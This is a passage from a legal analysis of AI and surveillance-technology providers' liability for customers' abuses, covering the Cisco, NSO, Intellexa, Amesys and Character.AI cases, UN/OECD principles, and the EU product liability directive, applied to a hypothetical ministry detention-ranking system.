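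She argued that suits like this one interfere with foreign policy because courts must examine what foreign governments did. She also thought Congress, not the courts, should decide who may sue. Congress had already passed a narrower law for torture victims, and the Supreme Court had never used the power it described in 2004. The majority left open only claims for three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: violation of safe conducts, infringement of ambassadors' rights, and piracy.

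Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined on this point by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She asked why judges could allow suits over piracy without express permission from Congress, but not suits over torture. She thought courts should consider the risks to foreign policy case by case. In this case, the US government and Congress had repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had filed no objection to the suit. She also cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

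The American plaintiff had also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight justices held that this does not include people who merely help. Sotomayor disagreed, giving the example of a company that sets up and equips a torture chamber. Jackson and Kagan accepted the result but did not think Congress must always use the words "aid" and "abet" to make helpers liable.

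The Court therefore did not decide whether customizing technology for an abusive government makes a company complicit. Under its reading of the Alien Tort Statute, victims cannot use that statute to sue even the torturers themselves, and must rely on another law, such as the 1991 Act. Sotomayor wrote that everyone agreed Cisco would have violated international law if the allegations were true. Her remark is weak evidence of how a contested case would end, because Cisco had chosen not to dispute before the Supreme Court that international law recognises accomplice liability.

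The ruling could also help companies whose employees worked alongside abusive officials. CACI (2026), a military contractor, cited it in July when it asked a federal appeals court to throw out a judgment over the torture of detainees in Iraq. The trial court had held the company responsible for employees who allegedly conspired with the soldiers who abused them.

### The routes that remain

In the United States, victims can still sue under the 1991 Act a person who orders torture, but this helps the ministry's detainees only if they were tortured. They could also try suing under state tort law, since the Supreme Court ruled only on two federal statutes. They would have to persuade a judge to apply that law to detentions abroad, and would face the domestic rules on accomplices. Congress could create a new right to sue. For now, White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting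 liability* (2026) suggests that companies may also pay fewer settlements, because victims have less leverage.

Compliance with export rules would not be a complete defence to the remaining claims, because a government that leaves a product unrestricted has not approved everything a seller might help a customer do with it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco, emphasises that Commerce Department regulations permitted Cisco's sales. Berzon had already answered that the regulations Cisco cited covered items such as batons and shields and did not regulate networking equipment.

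Providers could also face criminal prosecution abroad. Many countries can prosecute serious international crimes committed elsewhere, usually under certain conditions, and French judges have investigated surveillance companies over their sales to repressive governments. These prosecutions do not depend on the Alien Tort Statute, but the accused may need some connection to the country, and a foreign court may have difficulty getting documents or witnesses from an American provider.

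The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies. Under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, a person is responsible for helping with a crime if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. This wording was a compromise between governments that wanted to require specific intent and those that wanted to keep the older knowledge test. The statute does not specify whether facilitating the crime must be the person's only or main purpose.

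Scheindlin and David Scheffer, the lead US negotiator, read the phrase together with the treaty's general definition of intent, which includes being aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". On their reading, an engineer who deliberately maintains a system, knowing that unlawful detentions will follow, could meet the test without wanting anyone detained. In a 2016 judgment about bribed witnesses, however, the court's judges said that a helper must aim to facilitate the offence and that knowledge alone is not enough.

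Another provision of the treaty covers people who contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. Under it, knowing what the group intends can be enough, so a prosecutor who could not prove an engineer's purpose might use it instead.

### Applying these tests to the ministry

A prosecutor would first have to show that the detentions were an international crime. Under the Rome Statute, unlawful imprisonment is a crime against humanity only when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Detaining hundreds of people under a policy against government critics might qualify. It would be harder to include people whom officers held by mistake, unless those detentions were part of the same attack and not just poor police work.

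Even if the detentions were a crime, the provider in version A has a good defence. Scheindlin might have compared access to a standard model with the computers IBM sold to the prisons department. Berzon's test is less favourable to the provider, because the model scored every file and so strongly influenced whom the officers detained. But nobody at the provider knew about the ranking, and the I.G. Farben employees were acquitted for a similar reason.

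In version B, the old verdicts train the software to recognise the people the government wants to find, much as Cisco's signatures allegedly did. This training would probably count as substantial help under either judge's approach. Under Berzon's knowledge standard, a court could conclude from the published reports of detentions without charge that the specialists were aware of a substantial likelihood of more, but a prosecutor who had to prove purpose would probably fail.

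Version C resembles the plaintiffs' account of Cisco much more closely, because the engineers build the whole system and stay to maintain it. They also help produce something close to a list of targets. After the Second World War, an American tribunal convicted Waldemar Klingelhoefer, a member of a German killing unit, partly because he had handed over lists of Communist officials knowing that the unit would execute those officials. The engineers' link to the harm is less direct than his, since the ministry chose the 40,000 people and its officers decide whom to detain. But from the fourth month the engineers know how the officers use the list, which is enough under the knowledge standard.

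Their purpose is harder to prove, and the proof would probably depend on how the provider won and carried out the work. If its sales proposal promised to help the ministry find demonstrators, a prosecutor could argue that the provider sold repression as a feature, as Cisco allegedly did. The case would be weaker if the ministry asked for the rule halfway through the project and an engineer objected before adding it.

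The prosecutor would also have to choose whom to charge. An engineer who only repairs the database connections could cite Drosihn's acquittal, but the engineer who wrote the scoring method would find that difficult, as would a manager who extended the contract after hearing about the detentions.

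## Suppliers that keep supporting or operating a system

A company that customizes a system before delivery has to predict what the customer will do with it, but one that is still working on the system when the abuse begins may be able to see the abuse and can stop helping. Cisco's accusers alleged that it helped both to design China's surveillance system and to maintain it afterwards.

Some kinds of continuing support involve a supplier more deeply than others. A supplier can send a routine update to every customer without learning anything about them, although the update may keep an abusive system running. Troubleshooting usually requires looking at one customer's system, and a technician who connects remotely to find out why a search failed may see whom the customer was searching for. If the supplier operates the system itself, a court may be able to treat it as the wrongdoer without relying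 on accomplice law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which supported the plaintiffs in the Cisco case, accepted that a company should not be liable solely because customers misuse its technology in ways "beyond the ongoing control" of the company. A supplier that can still log in to the system would find it harder to use that defence.

The best-documented examples come from commercial spyware, which secretly takes over a phone and copies its messages, calls and location. Its makers sell it to governments and usually say that the governments operate it.

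### Who operated Pegasus

In 2019 WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued the Israeli company NSO Group over its spyware, Pegasus, which had been used to target about 1,400 WhatsApp users. NSO has consistently maintained that it "does not operate Pegasus and is not privy to the data collected", as it wrote in a 2023 letter to the EU's data protection supervisor, quoted in Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025).

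The lawsuit gave outsiders a rare chance to check. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton repeatedly refused to excuse NSO from disclosing evidence. According to her December 2024 ruling, which EPIC's *WhatsApp v NSO Group* (2024) reproduces, NSO's customers began an infection by sending specially prepared files with a modified version of WhatsApp, which NSO called the WhatsApp Installation Server. The files eventually let the customers watch the target's phone.

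According to WhatsApp's court filings, which became public in November 2024 and drew on testimony from NSO's own staff, customers had a much smaller role in operating Pegasus than NSO claimed. A customer entered a phone number and started the installation, and NSO's technology did the rest. When WhatsApp's security changes blocked one method of infection, NSO developed another, even after WhatsApp had sued. NSO had also cut off ten customers for abusing Pegasus, according to the filings. Governments therefore chose the targets, but NSO kept Pegasus working and could withdraw access to it.

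Hamilton held NSO liable for breaking federal and Californian computer-crime laws and for breach of contract. *NSO Found Liable for Violating the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025) explains that she found Pegasus had exploited WhatsApp's servers to obtain information from the phones, which exceeded any access WhatsApp had authorised. NSO was liable for its own conduct, so she did not have to decide whether it was an accomplice to its customers' surveillance.

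However, the claim belonged to WhatsApp, not to the people whose phones NSO's customers had targeted. The ministry's detainees could not easily bring a similar claim, because the AI provider in the running example has not broken into anyone's servers.

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $444,000 in compensatory damages and $167 million in punitive damages against NSO (SecurityWeek, 2025). Judge Hamilton found the punitive award excessive and cut it to $4,002,471 (MLex, *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case*, 2025). The reduced award is nine times the compensatory damages and brings the total to about $4.4 million.

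The injunction may matter more to NSO than the money. It bars NSO from creating accounts on WhatsApp, collecting data from it or developing software that interacts with it without WhatsApp's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking* (2025). NSO had told Judge Hamilton that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. But she refused to extend the order to foreign governments, including NSO's customers, which were not parties to the case (Wombatech's *NSO permanently barred from targeting WhatsApp users with Pegasus spyware* (2025)).

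NSO has appealed against the findings of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). It was still filing arguments in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026), so all three could still change.

WhatsApp has failed to prove that NSO broke the injunction. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Its evidence came from a Meta investigator who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associates with NSO's testing. Hamilton refused in October because the evidence was not "clear and convincing", according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). WhatsApp had withheld details of its detection methods, fearing that spyware companies would learn to evade them. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group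 Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry".

If a company with Meta's resources has trouble proving what a supplier is doing now, a released detainee will have far more trouble. To prove it, the detainee would probably need a whistleblower or a court order for the provider's support records.

### Intellexa's remote access

Intellexa, a rival of NSO, makes spyware called Predator. In December 2025 journalists at Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on leaked company files, which Amnesty International helped to verify. The files included a recording of a mid-2023 training session for support staff.

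In the recording, an instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, to connect to a Predator system on a customer's premises. An on-screen list shows code names for at least ten apparent customers. When a staff member asks whether this is a test system, the instructor replies that it is a live "customer environment". Nothing in the video indicates that the customer approved the connection.

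The instructor then spends half an hour browsing the system's logs. They include an apparently unsuccessful attempt to infect the phone of someone in Kazakhstan, along with the target's internet address and the phone's software version. Another window shows the login page of what Amnesty believes is the dashboard customers use to choose targets and read stolen messages.

A pre-filled username suggests that someone had logged in to the dashboard from that computer before, but the video does not show Intellexa's staff reading a victim's messages. Amnesty concludes that the staff had the technical means to access such messages, but cautions that Intellexa may not have had this access for every customer, or at all times.

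Remote support can be innocent, since complicated software breaks and needs repair. In *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims*, one person in the industry says that customers grant access through TeamViewer only for as long as a repair takes, and supervise it. That arrangement is sensible, but no customer appears to be supervising in the Intellexa video.

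Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, replied through a lawyer that he had not "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else". He later told Inside Story that national agencies choose the targets and carry out operations "without our knowledge", according to EDRi's *Predatorgate*. The video makes it hard to believe that the company could not have known what at least one customer was doing. It does not show what Dilian himself knew, or what Intellexa's staff could see in Greece.

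### The Greek convictions

The Greek scandal began in 2022, when the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis discovered that someone had targeted their phones with Predator. The government has denied any political involvement. In 2024 the authorities at Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence service and political officials, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in 'Predatorgate' scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026).

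On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Tal Dilian, the founder of Intellexa, and three others. According to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), the others included Sara Hamou, Dilian's business partner, and Felix Bitzios, an Intellexa executive. The fourth person convicted, Yiannis Lavranos, owned the Greek security firm that bought Predator. The offences included unlawful access to an information system and violating the secrecy of telephone communications. The case covered 87 phones, most of which the defendants had only tried to infect.

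The Press Project's *Predator wiretapping trial* reports the presiding judge's finding that the defendants, together with other accomplices, "committed the acts with common intent" and gained access to personal data and conversations. That finding makes them joint perpetrators, convicted of more than selling a dangerous product. The verdict is therefore a weaker precedent against ordinary suppliers than the headlines suggest, because a supplier that really left everything to the customer could argue that its case differs from Intellexa's.

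The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, though the law caps time served at eight years, and suspended the sentences pending appeal. On 1 December 2026, the Greek site Dnews described the appeal trial as imminent. Eight victims have also sued Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, and a hearing is due in April, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026).

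Prosecutors are also supposed to examine whether the four and six other people committed espionage. No state official has been convicted. The newspaper Ta Nea reported that the Supreme Court's prosecutor shelved the wiretapping case again in November 2026, after a complaint by an intelligence service official. So far, a court has punished only the suppliers, although the customer is usually expected to be held responsible first.

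### Amesys and Nexa in France

French judges have been considering whether a surveillance company can be an accomplice to torture. Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. Some of its former managers later ran Nexa Technologies, which sold a similar system to Egypt and later entered a sales alliance with Intellexa. Human rights groups complained to French prosecutors about Libya in 2011 and about Egypt in 2017, alleging that the authorities used the systems to find opponents, whom they then tortured. Both companies have denied wrongdoing.

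In 2021 investigating judges brought preliminary charges against both companies and several executives for complicity in torture in Libya and in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt. A preliminary charge in France means that a judge sees serious or consistent evidence, and it is not a finding of guilt.

In November 2022 the Paris appeal court upheld the Libya charges against Amesys and its executives but cancelled those against two employees. Soon afterwards it reportedly lifted the charges over Egypt, leaving Nexa and its managers as "assisted witnesses". Judges can question assisted witnesses but cannot send them to trial without charging them again. By the end of 2022, eleven years after the first complaint, neither case had reached trial.

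The French cases matter to AI providers mainly because they address what an accomplice must know or intend. In 2021, France's highest criminal court ruled in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria. It held that someone who knows that others are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity, and helps them, is complicit even without sharing their aims. A provider that keeps maintaining a system after learning of the abuse could find it hard to defend itself by arguing that it only wanted its fee.

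### How far the comparison with AI goes

Spyware cases show that even if the customer operates the system under the contract, this may not be what happens in practice. The location of the servers doesn't settle who operates the system either, since Intellexa's staff could access machines inside their customers' buildings. If the specialists in version B of the running example kept a remote connection to the ministry's servers for repairs, they could end up seeing the scores of the people officers were about to detain.

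But a general-purpose AI model differs from spyware in two ways that make continued support much less suspicious. First, nearly all of its customers use it lawfully. Governments can also use spyware lawfully, for example with a warrant, but its basic function is to break into a phone without the owner's consent. An engineer who repairs the Predator spyware knows that every customer has it for that purpose, while an engineer who repairs a language model may be helping a hospital write letters.

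Second, an AI provider normally runs its model for all its customers. If operating the system were enough to make a supplier responsible, the provider in version A, which has never discussed the project, would oddly be more responsible than the specialists in version B, who trained a model to repeat the ministry's judgments and then handed it over. Running the model gives the provider in version A a way to stop the harm, but a fair test of responsibility must also depend on what the provider knew, or should have known, about this customer.

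### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a more general way to judge suppliers. They distinguish three ways a company can be connected to a harm and set out a different responsibility for each.

| Relation | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own actions produce the harm | Stop, and provide a remedy |
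| Contributing | The company helps or encourages someone else to do harm, or adds to harm that several parties do together | Stop its contribution, press the others to stop, and help provide a remedy |
| Directly linked | A business partner does harm that is connected to the company's product or service, without a contribution from the company | Press the partner to stop, and consider leaving if that fails |

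The principles call a company's ability to change a wrongdoer's behaviour "leverage". A provider can use leverage by threatening to withdraw its engineers or by suspending some services, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Before leaving altogether, it should consider how severe the abuse is and whether its departure would itself hurt people.

The line between contributing to harm and being linked to it matters most for suppliers, because only a company that has contributed is expected to help repair the damage. In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office drew this line by considering how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to prevent it were. The office also warned that a bank which learns of a client's abuses and takes no reasonable steps over time may eventually be contributing to them, even if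 it was only linked to them at first.

A 2012 guide from the same office includes an example of contributing to harm that closely resembles the ministry case. In it, a company supplies data about internet users to a government, which uses the data to trace and prosecute dissidents. The office's B-Tech project, which applies the principles to technology companies, expects companies to look for harm from customers' use of their products themselves. They can respond through product design as well as through contracts and sales decisions.

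The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same three relations. Its 2018 general guidance adds that a contribution must be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial help, and that a business relationship with a wrongdoer is not in itself a contribution. The OECD's 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* adapts this approach to AI. Companies should adopt a policy, look for risks, act on them, check whether the action worked, report on it and help repair harm. They should repeat these steps as circumstances change, so a check before signing the contract would not be enough for a customer like the ministry.

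A detainee cannot sue under the OECD's rules but could complain to a National Contact Point, an office that participating governments run to handle disputes about companies' conduct. These offices can offer mediation but cannot order a company to pay. The EFF considers such voluntary and informal mechanisms largely ineffective.

### Where the three versions fall

The provider in version A is probably only linked to the detentions at first, because it gives the ministry the same service as its other customers and no employee knows about the ranking. This is debatable, since human rights groups had already published their reports and a provider that sells to interior ministries should arguably read them. If a reviewer then discovers the ranking and the provider leaves the account open, the provider moves closer to contributing to the detentions with every batch of files it scores.

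In version B the provider may well have contributed by the day of the handover, because its specialists knew the purpose and had reason to expect abuse. It can still refuse to help again afterward. Suppose the ministry returns a year later and asks the specialists to retrain the model on its latest verdicts. The detentions may be public by then, and if the specialists agreed, they would be contributing with much better knowledge than they had the first time.

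Version C is the clearest case. The provider is contributing to the detentions at least from the fourth month, when its engineers learn of them and keep working, and arguably from the day an engineer wrote the rule about demonstrations into the scoring method. It probably isn't causing the detentions in the UN sense, because the officers still decide whom to hold.

If the engineers in version C removed the rule and shut down the list in the fifth month, the provider would stop contributing to new detentions. It would still be expected to help the people officers had already detained, perhaps by giving their lawyers the records that show why the system ranked them so high.

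## Product liability for a model built into someone else's product

A claim over a defective product, unlike a claim against an accomplice, can succeed even if nobody at the provider had heard of the customer. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, however careful it was. But a model that runs inside another company's product is a component, and American courts are more lenient towards component suppliers.

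### The component-parts rule

In 1996 McArthur Davis was working at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis when a metal press closed on his hand. He lost three fingers and half his thumb. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, which stops the machine when a hand breaks its beam. But a robot on Sharp's production line stood in the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that light curtain off.

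A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, finding that the press was safe when it left Komatsu's factory. On appeal, federal judges asked the Tennessee Supreme Court what the state's rule was. Justice Frank Drowota (2001), in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, adopted section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 5, the supplier of a component is liable in two situations:

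- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The supplier of a sound component can therefore be liable only if it helped design the defective product that contains it. According to the official commentary, wider liability would be unjust and inefficient because suppliers would have to examine products they had no role in developing. Other courts that Drowota quotes feared that suppliers would need an expert in every customer's line of business, and that the cost would stifle innovation. He found that every court to consider the rule had adopted it.

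Under the commentary, substantial participation can include designing a component specifically for the finished product, helping to change the product so that the component fits, or playing a substantial role in choosing the component. Building a component to the buyer's specifications, or merely giving technical advice about it, is not enough.

An earlier Tennessee case shows how much this protects suppliers. The maker of a foundry furnace knew how its customer planned to install it, but had not designed the installation, which left an open pit around the furnace. A worker fell into the pit and won a jury verdict, but the judge overturned it because the furnace itself worked properly and the customer had created the pit. The maker was not liable even though it knew about the plan, whereas such knowledge matters a great deal in accomplice law.

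Engineers at Orii, another of Sharp's suppliers, drew the layout of the whole production line where Davis had his accident. Orii also supplied the master control panel and the restart alarm, which Davis said he did not hear. Drawing the layout looks much more like substantial participation than selling a press does, but Orii settled, so no court decided whether it was liable. Drowota did not decide whether Komatsu was liable either, since the federal judges had asked him only to define the rule.

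The reasons for the rule apply well to API access, because a provider with a million business customers can't review every product that uses its model. But they apply poorly to a provider whose engineers work in the customer's design team, because that provider already has the expertise the courts did not want to make suppliers acquire.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, applied the component-parts rule to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mental health deteriorated, and he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, which had not released the app.

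Conway's order, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), sets out what Google had allegedly contributed:

- **The model.** The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. According to Garcia, they began working on their startup while still employed there, and the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google".
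- **Technology for the app.** Google allegedly contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development.
- **Computing power.** From May 2023, Google's cloud business supplied specialised chips, in return for a note it could convert into shares.

In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired the founders. The deal helps show how close the companies were, but it can't have contributed to the death.

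Google asked Conway to dismiss the claims against it. On the component-parts claim, she agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if the startup had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and that there would have been no product without Google's chips. Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its messages.

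This part of the order is debatable. Conway contrasted Google with a car-seat supplier that had designed its seats together with the carmaker Saturn. Another judge of the same court had found no substantial participation by that supplier, because most components are designed to work within a finished product. It is odd if supplying computing power helps make a company liable when designing a seat with the carmaker isn't enough. Chips may be necessary to run a chatbot without affecting how human it sounds. Google also had an argument based on the dates, since the chatbots had launched about half a year before the cloud partnership began.

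The claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies also survived. Conway required actual knowledge of the wrong, so ignoring warning signs would not have been enough. She found Garcia's allegations sufficient because Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its models, including the risk that people would attribute too much meaning to their text. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability doesn't require knowledge of the defect. Conway replied that a helper could still know that a company was distributing a defective product.

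On substantial assistance, she distinguished Google from the social media companies in Taamneh, whose services were open to everyone. She wrote that Google's cloud services were available only to "highly sophisticated parties" and that Google had fitted them to the startup's specific needs, so the customization counted against Google. Her finding on knowledge could also worry AI companies that study the dangers of their own models. However, Google's research concerned LaMDA, and Garcia would still have had to connect that research to the app.

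Garcia also had to show that the app was a product, because American courts generally don't treat ideas or information as products. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design choices, such as the chatbots' human mannerisms and the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within the app. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

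These were all rulings on a motion to dismiss, so they show only that Garcia's allegations, if true, stated a plausible claim. Nobody had proved that Google's technology was in the app, that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

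In January 2026 the defendants, including Google, agreed to settle, so no court will test those allegations unless the case reopens. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the lawsuit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The earlier order does not bind other judges, but lawyers can still use it to show that a supplier's involvement in an AI product can be enough to keep the supplier in a lawsuit.

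### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. It applies to products that a company first supplies or puts into use in the EU after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers earlier products.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles the question that Conway had to answer about apps. According to the recitals (the explanatory part) of its final draft, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is still not a product, and neither is free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

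A component can be software or a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. An example in the recitals is live traffic data for a navigation system. A model that a product uses through an API could also qualify. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the victim can claim from the component's maker as well as the product's, provided the product's maker integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Neither maker can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

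Under the directive, a component maker has a defence if it proves that the fault lies in the product's design or in the product maker's instructions. This protects an API provider much as the American rule does. But the directive has no separate rule for a supplier that provides a sound component and helps to design a defective product. It also doesn't cover services as such, so it may not apply to an engineer who only gives advice, though it does apply to one who writes the software.

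Control matters much more under the directive than in American accomplice law. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if it still controls the product and the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A provider that runs its model for customers therefore remains exposed to liability for defects that arise later. A provider that hands over a model it cannot update is less exposed, though it may still be liable for any defect present at the handover.

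### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer itself. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change or increase the danger. (The AI Act has its own test for when someone who modifies a model takes on the legal duties of its provider.)

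A company that downloads a model designed to summarise documents and fine-tunes it to recommend drug doses probably becomes a manufacturer of the modified model. If the company fine-tunes the model on the provider's own platform instead, the provider has arguably authorised the change, so the model may still be within the provider's control. Providers that offer fine-tuning as a service may therefore keep more liability than those that release their weights.

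The company that made the modification can escape liability if the defect relates to a part it did not affect. This rule is much harder to apply to a fine-tuned model than to a machine with a new motor, because training on a narrow task can change how the model behaves on other tasks, as the experiment with insecure code showed. A court might need to compare the original and modified models to find out which company introduced the defect.

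### Which harms count

The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, although victims may be able to claim for them under other laws.

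These exclusions matter a great deal for AI, which often harms people through its decisions. If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has probably suffered only a financial loss. Similarly, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the seller of an AI agent is strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent wastes.

A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut both presumptions. These rules would help someone injured by a model they cannot examine.

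The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability compensates visible harms but may discourage AI systems whose larger benefits are harder to see. EU lawmakers, however, consider strict liability the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. McGinnis's objection is stronger for a general model with countless uses than for a custom system, because a provider that knows the intended use can estimate the risk and include it in the price.

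### National laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and not all are ready. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Victims generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so a delay could leave some of them relying on the old law.

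The European Commission also proposed a law that would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but later withdrew it. Without that law, there are gaps in the rules, including on how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Jahangir (2026) discussed this issue with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In October, lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

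### A robot that hits a pedestrian

The two systems are easiest to compare in a case of physical injury. Suppose a company sells delivery robots that use a provider's model to interpret camera images, and one robot breaks a pedestrian's hip. The table shows a different cause of the injury for each level of help from the provider, and it assumes that an American court accepts the model as a product.

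| | What went wrong | US component-parts rule | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The robot maker let the robot keep moving during the two seconds it waits for an answer | Provider probably not liable: the model is sound and the provider had no part in the design | Provider probably not liable: the fault is in the robot's design |
| Supported fine-tuning | The provider's specialists trained the model only on daylight images, so it misses people at night | Provider probably liable for a defective component | Provider probably liable, unless the robot maker's instructions caused the fault |
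| Co-designed system | The provider's engineers decided to keep the robot moving while it waits | Provider probably liable for participating in the design | Provider probably liable if its engineers wrote the faulty software, less clearly if they only advised |

Customization generally increases the provider's risk of liability, but an API provider can also be liable for a defect in its standard model. If the model regularly fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, the provider could be liable under both systems even if it has never spoken to the robot maker. Its best argument might be that it did not design a general model to steer robots and had warned customers against that use. A European court would consider the warning and whether this use was reasonably foreseeable.

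The provider might avoid liability in the fine-tuning case if the robot maker chose the daylight images and trained the model itself with the provider's standard tools. An American court might well decide that the provider had supplied only a sound component and technical services. In Europe, the provider could blame the robot maker's design or instructions, but it might have to explain why the tools it operates let the customer create such a dangerous model.

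### Why the ministry's detainees mostly fall outside

The ministry's detainees would have trouble using either liability system, even in version C, where the provider's engineers build the whole ranking. The EU directive covers products supplied or put into use in the EU, so it would not apply to a ministry elsewhere. Losing three weeks of freedom is also not on the directive's list of harms, and being singled out for attending a demonstration resembles the discrimination and privacy harms that do not count by themselves.

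If the ministry belonged to an EU country, a detainee who developed a medically recognised psychological illness could have a claim, even though the customer is a government, because the provider sells the system commercially. The detainee would still have to show that the system was defective. That would be easier for someone it ranked highly because of a misdialled call than for someone the ministry wanted to detain. But the provider could not defend the rule about demonstrations merely by saying that the ministry had ordered it, because a product's safety depends on what people are entitled to expect and what the law requires.

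In the United States, section 5 covers harm to people or property, and a court might not treat detention alone as such harm. The provider could also argue that a score from 0 to 100 is information, or that a system built for one ministry is a service. Conway's approach would help the detainees a little, because they could challenge the scoring method's design rather than what the scores express. If an engineer was careless, they could try suing for negligence, which does not require a defective product.

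## Liability for the work of embedded engineers

An engineer's carelessness can make a provider liable even if the model works well and nobody at headquarters knew about the mistake. Suppose an engineer in version C writes code that treats a misdialled call as contact with a suspect, and officers detain the caller. The caller could base a claim on the engineer's work alone. The provider in version A does not face this risk, because none of its employees works on the ministry's system.

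### An employer answers for its employees

Under American law, an employer must compensate people whom its employees wrongfully injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The U.S. Supreme Court justified this rule in *Standard Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1909) by reasoning that employees are conducting the employer's affairs, so the employer has to see that others are not injured.

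The employee must first have committed a wrong. In a negligence claim, the detainee would have to prove that the engineer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm the law recognises.

Microsoft's managers may not have known what the engineers closest to Unit 8200 knew, but an employer can be vicariously liable for its employees' careless work whatever its managers knew. A provider therefore gains little here by keeping its managers uninformed.

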